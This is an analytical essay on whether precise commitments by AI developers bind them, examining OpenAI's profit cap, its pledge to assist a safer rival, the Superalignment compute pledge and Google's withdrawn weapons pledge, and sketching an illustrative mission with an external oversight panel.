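That consumer group would have an easier case if OpenAI had promised something a judge could measure. Critics of vague missions often assume that clearer wording would have made developers keep their promises. That assumption can be checked against four precise promises. OpenAI capped its investors' profits, promised to help a safer rival, and pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Google promised not to build AI for weapons.

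A precise promise may prevent a change, or it may only make the change visible and open to criticism. If a landlord promises a "reasonable" rent and then charges $2,000, his tenants can complain, but they can't be sure he broke his promise. If he had promised $1,500, they would know he had, but without a lease they would still have to pay $2,000 or move out.

### The profit cap

The cap of 100 times applied only to the first investors. OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected those caps to be lower. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". Under a cap of nine times, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million, compared with $1 billion in the first round.

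The nonprofit's board and the investors could judge whether there was a breach because they had the contracts, but outsiders knew much less. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025, although in 2019 OpenAI had led readers to expect lower caps. At that rate, a cap of 100 would reach about 620 after ten years.

OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 recapitalisation. Altman explained that the cap had suited a world with one dominant AGI project. But OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had justified the cap differently, as a way to reduce the temptation to make unlimited money by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Competition probably makes that temptation stronger.

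The nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps and received ordinary shares, 26 per cent of the company. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much money the company eventually makes. Let *V* be the total value that the owners share, and *C* the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Once *V* exceeds *C*, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the old structure, and it receives 0.26*V* under the new one. The two are equal when

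*V* = *C*/0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*.

Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If the owners shared $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $312 billion as a shareholder but only $200 billion under the caps. If they shared $10 trillion, it would get $2.6 trillion as a shareholder instead of $9 trillion under the caps. These figures ignore the extra shares the nonprofit may receive and any rise in the caps. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the same trade-off. The coalition regrets losing a limit on investors' influence if OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful, but accepts that the nonprofit can now start spending sooner.

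The cap was removed despite being precise, but its precision probably helped the nonprofit get paid for giving it up, because the nonprofit had a definite claim to the excess profits that bankers could try to value.

### The promise to help a safer rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

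The promise includes a probability and a deadline, but nobody can measure that probability directly. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters give a rival a 40 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, while the rival's own forecasters say 60 per cent. OpenAI can keep competing and say that the trigger hasn't been met. It can also decide that the rival isn't careful enough to deserve help. The Charter gives nobody else the authority to decide either question.

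OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the clause. According to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour. That month Altman published new principles without the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. However, the clause is still in the Charter, which OpenAI must keep publishing under its agreements with the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain has asked the company whether it remains committed to the clause and how it would carry it out.

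Altman also promised in the new principles to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't explain there why he had left out this one. He wrote instead that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with other AGI developers to solve safety problems before going further, which would be easier to reconcile with almost any decision. So far the omission seems to have had few consequences for OpenAI beyond some unfavourable coverage.

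### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote to the problem 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. If OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023, the team might get 20 of them for four years, or 5 each year, adding up to 20 per cent over the whole period. The words "to date" also tied the pledge to the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If its supply tripled each year, it would have 2,700 chips by the fourth year, and 20 chips would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

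The wording was only part of the team's problem. About six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on old hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. The company could have argued that safety work by other teams counted, since it had pledged the computing power to a problem rather than to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute". It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

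Only people with access to OpenAI's internal records could judge whether it had kept this promise, and they had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Sutskever, criticised the company anyway when he resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

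The 20 per cent figure didn't get the team its chips, but it turned the shortfall into news. Without the figure, Leike could only have complained that his team wanted more chips, which is probably true of every team at an AI company.

### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Google called its new principles "concrete standards", but said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

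The pledge followed a revolt over Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the American military. Kelleher (2018) recounts in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and dozens resigned. He thought the pledge was vague because it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose". Software that helps shoot down missiles might be allowed, for example, because its main purpose is to destroy missiles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also didn't say how anyone would hold the company to its principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

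This promise probably did constrain Google, at least for a while. In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the promise may not have been decisive.

In February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's explanation that "democracies should lead in AI development". Under the new wording, reported in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), Google will use "appropriate human oversight" to stay in line with "widely accepted principles of international law". Because the original promise was specific, the campaign group EPIC could call it broken in *Google Rolls Back Responsible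 AI Principles* (2025). If Google had promised only to use AI responsibly, it could have taken up weapons work without revising the promise.

### What made a promise costly to break

| Promise | Measurable part | Who could judge a breach | Did it prevent anything? | What dropping or missing it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | 100 times the first investors' money | The nonprofit's board and the investors | It limited investors' claims until 2025 | Shares for the nonprofit |
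| Help for a safer rival | A better-than-even chance of AGI within two years | OpenAI | Nothing known | Some bad press |
| Computing power | 20 per cent of the 2023 supply | OpenAI | Nothing known | Public criticism |
| No AI for weapons | Few clear limits | Google | Perhaps one bid, in 2018 | Public criticism |

Of the four commitments, only the profit cap gave someone else a legal claim, and it is the only one OpenAI or Google had to pay to drop. The other three mainly made changing course more embarrassing.

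A vague standard can have more effect than a precise one if somebody has the authority to apply it. OpenAI's safety committee has to judge models by a mission that hardly defines anything. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain reports that, by his account, nobody at the company resisted. The promise of 20 per cent isn't known to have caused any delays. It isn't public how long the committee's delays lasted, or whether the company would have waited anyway.

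### What research on goals adds

In a 2002 review of their decades of research on how goals affect performance, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reported that people with specific, difficult goals usually did better than people whose goal was to do their best. In a 1970s study by Latham and a colleague, logging truck drivers who were told to do their best loaded their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal weight limit. When the same drivers were given a target of 94 per cent, they reached about 90 per cent within months, for no extra pay.

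"Do your best" lets people decide what is good enough, and so does "benefits all of humanity", which is an argument for adding numbers to a mission. But Locke and Latham found that goals work best when people are committed to them and can track their progress. The Superalignment team couldn't track its progress towards 20 per cent because nobody had decided how to calculate it.

The truck drivers also had little reason to prefer half-empty trucks, while OpenAI's managers had other uses for their chips. Goal-setting research mostly shows how a target helps people who accept it, and offers much less guidance on how to bind a company that would rather do something else.

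Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues described the dangers of specific goals in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009). In one of their examples, the retailer Sears gave its car mechanics a sales target of $147 an hour in the early 1990s, and the mechanics met it by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Locke and Latham replied that their critics relied too much on anecdotes, and that such cases show the harm of badly chosen goals. That may be true, but whoever writes a precise mission has to choose its targets long before anyone knows which ones are bad.

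### The costs of being precise

An AI developer could make the same mistake as Sears. If it promised to serve a billion people for free, it could keep its promise by giving each of them five poor answers a day. Its managers would have less reason to ask whether those people were better off, because the company would already have met its target.

Precise commitments also go out of date. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to review its safety rules at least once a year. By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, it hadn't updated them for 17 months. The framework still didn't specify safeguards for models with the most dangerous level of ability, even though OpenAI had by then rated GPT-6 Astra at that level for hacking. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

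Penalties can make companies promise less, because a law that makes every promise enforceable gives a company's lawyers good reason to remove the ambitious ones. California's AI safety law, SB 53, can penalise a developer that breaks its published safety framework. To comply with it, OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. In the older document OpenAI commits to working with outside testers, but in the new one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

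A precise mission can also split a coalition before the coalition has achieved anything. If OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to always publish everything, Sutskever would have had reason to object. If they had announced that they would stop sharing their science as they got closer to AGI, some of the researchers they wanted might have gone elsewhere. But an early split can be less damaging than a late one. Musk had already given millions of dollars by the time he and the other founders discovered how much they disagreed about control.

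Google was already divided when it made its precise pledge. It had lost dozens of employees over Project Maven, and the pledge gave the protesters much of what they wanted.

### Rewriting "benefits all of humanity"

A mission can keep a broad aim and add a few conditions that are harder to reinterpret. The following version and its numbers are invented only for illustration.

*OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In pursuing it, OpenAI accepts these terms:*

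- *Profit: No investor receives more than 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit owns the rest.*
- *Safety: At least 10 per cent of the chip-hours OpenAI uses each year go to safety research.*
- *Judge: A panel appointed by California's attorney general inspects OpenAI's records and reports every March. If OpenAI has missed a condition, it releases no new frontier model until the panel is satisfied.*
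- *Amendment: OpenAI publishes any proposed change, with its reasons, 180 days before a vote. The panel publishes its opinion. Only directors with no financial interest in the company may vote, and their votes are public.*

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The amendment procedure would let leaders follow Quinn's advice to become specific as they learn more, but they would have to make the changes in public. By contrast, outsiders had to compare OpenAI's tax returns to find changes to its mission.

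If OpenAI had adopted these terms in March 2019, they would have affected some later decisions but not others.

| Decision | Effect of the new terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit arm, 2019 | None | The first investors' cap was 100 |
| First product, 2020 | None | No condition covers products |
| Withholding GPT-4's details, 2023 | None | No condition covers openness |
| Rising profit cap, reported in 2023 | Exposed and delayed | A cap above 100 needs an amendment |
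| Release of the model GPT-4o, May 2024 | Perhaps blocked | Safety research may have received less than 10 per cent in 2023 |
| Plan to end nonprofit control, December 2024 | Partly exposed | Uncapped shares need an amendment, but a change of control doesn't |
| Recapitalisation, October 2025 | Delayed by about four days | OpenAI had announced its plan 176 days earlier |
| AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | None | No condition covers testing |

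The only decision the terms might have blocked is the release of GPT-4o. The Superalignment team's 1 to 2 per cent was far below the threshold, but other teams also worked on safety, and their share isn't public. The panel would have had to decide what counted as safety research, which is about as contentious as some of the questions the mission leaves open.

If OpenAI had published the full terms of the recapitalisation in May 2025, the notice period would have hardly changed the timing. It would have mattered only if somebody had used those months to persuade the directors to vote no. The public vote might have helped, because each director would have had to defend giving up the cap.

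OpenAI has recently tried something a little like the panel. In November 2026 it announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors get more access than outsiders usually do, but OpenAI set up the pilot itself, and the assessors are judging its safety work rather than whether it keeps to its mission.

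A company could evade the new terms in several ways. It could relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. It could give its safety researchers its oldest chips, since an hour on a slow chip counts as much as an hour on a fast one. It could also reward an investor through a separate contract. For instance, OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft would not count towards a cap on Microsoft's returns, although Microsoft presumably expects to profit from it.

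The panel could close some of these gaps by measuring the cost of computing instead of chip-hours, or by examining contracts with investors. But each new rule would make the mission longer and give the company's lawyers more wording to interpret in its favor. If the terms became burdensome enough, OpenAI's leaders and most of its staff could move to another company, leaving the panel to inspect the records of a company with hardly any researchers. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023.
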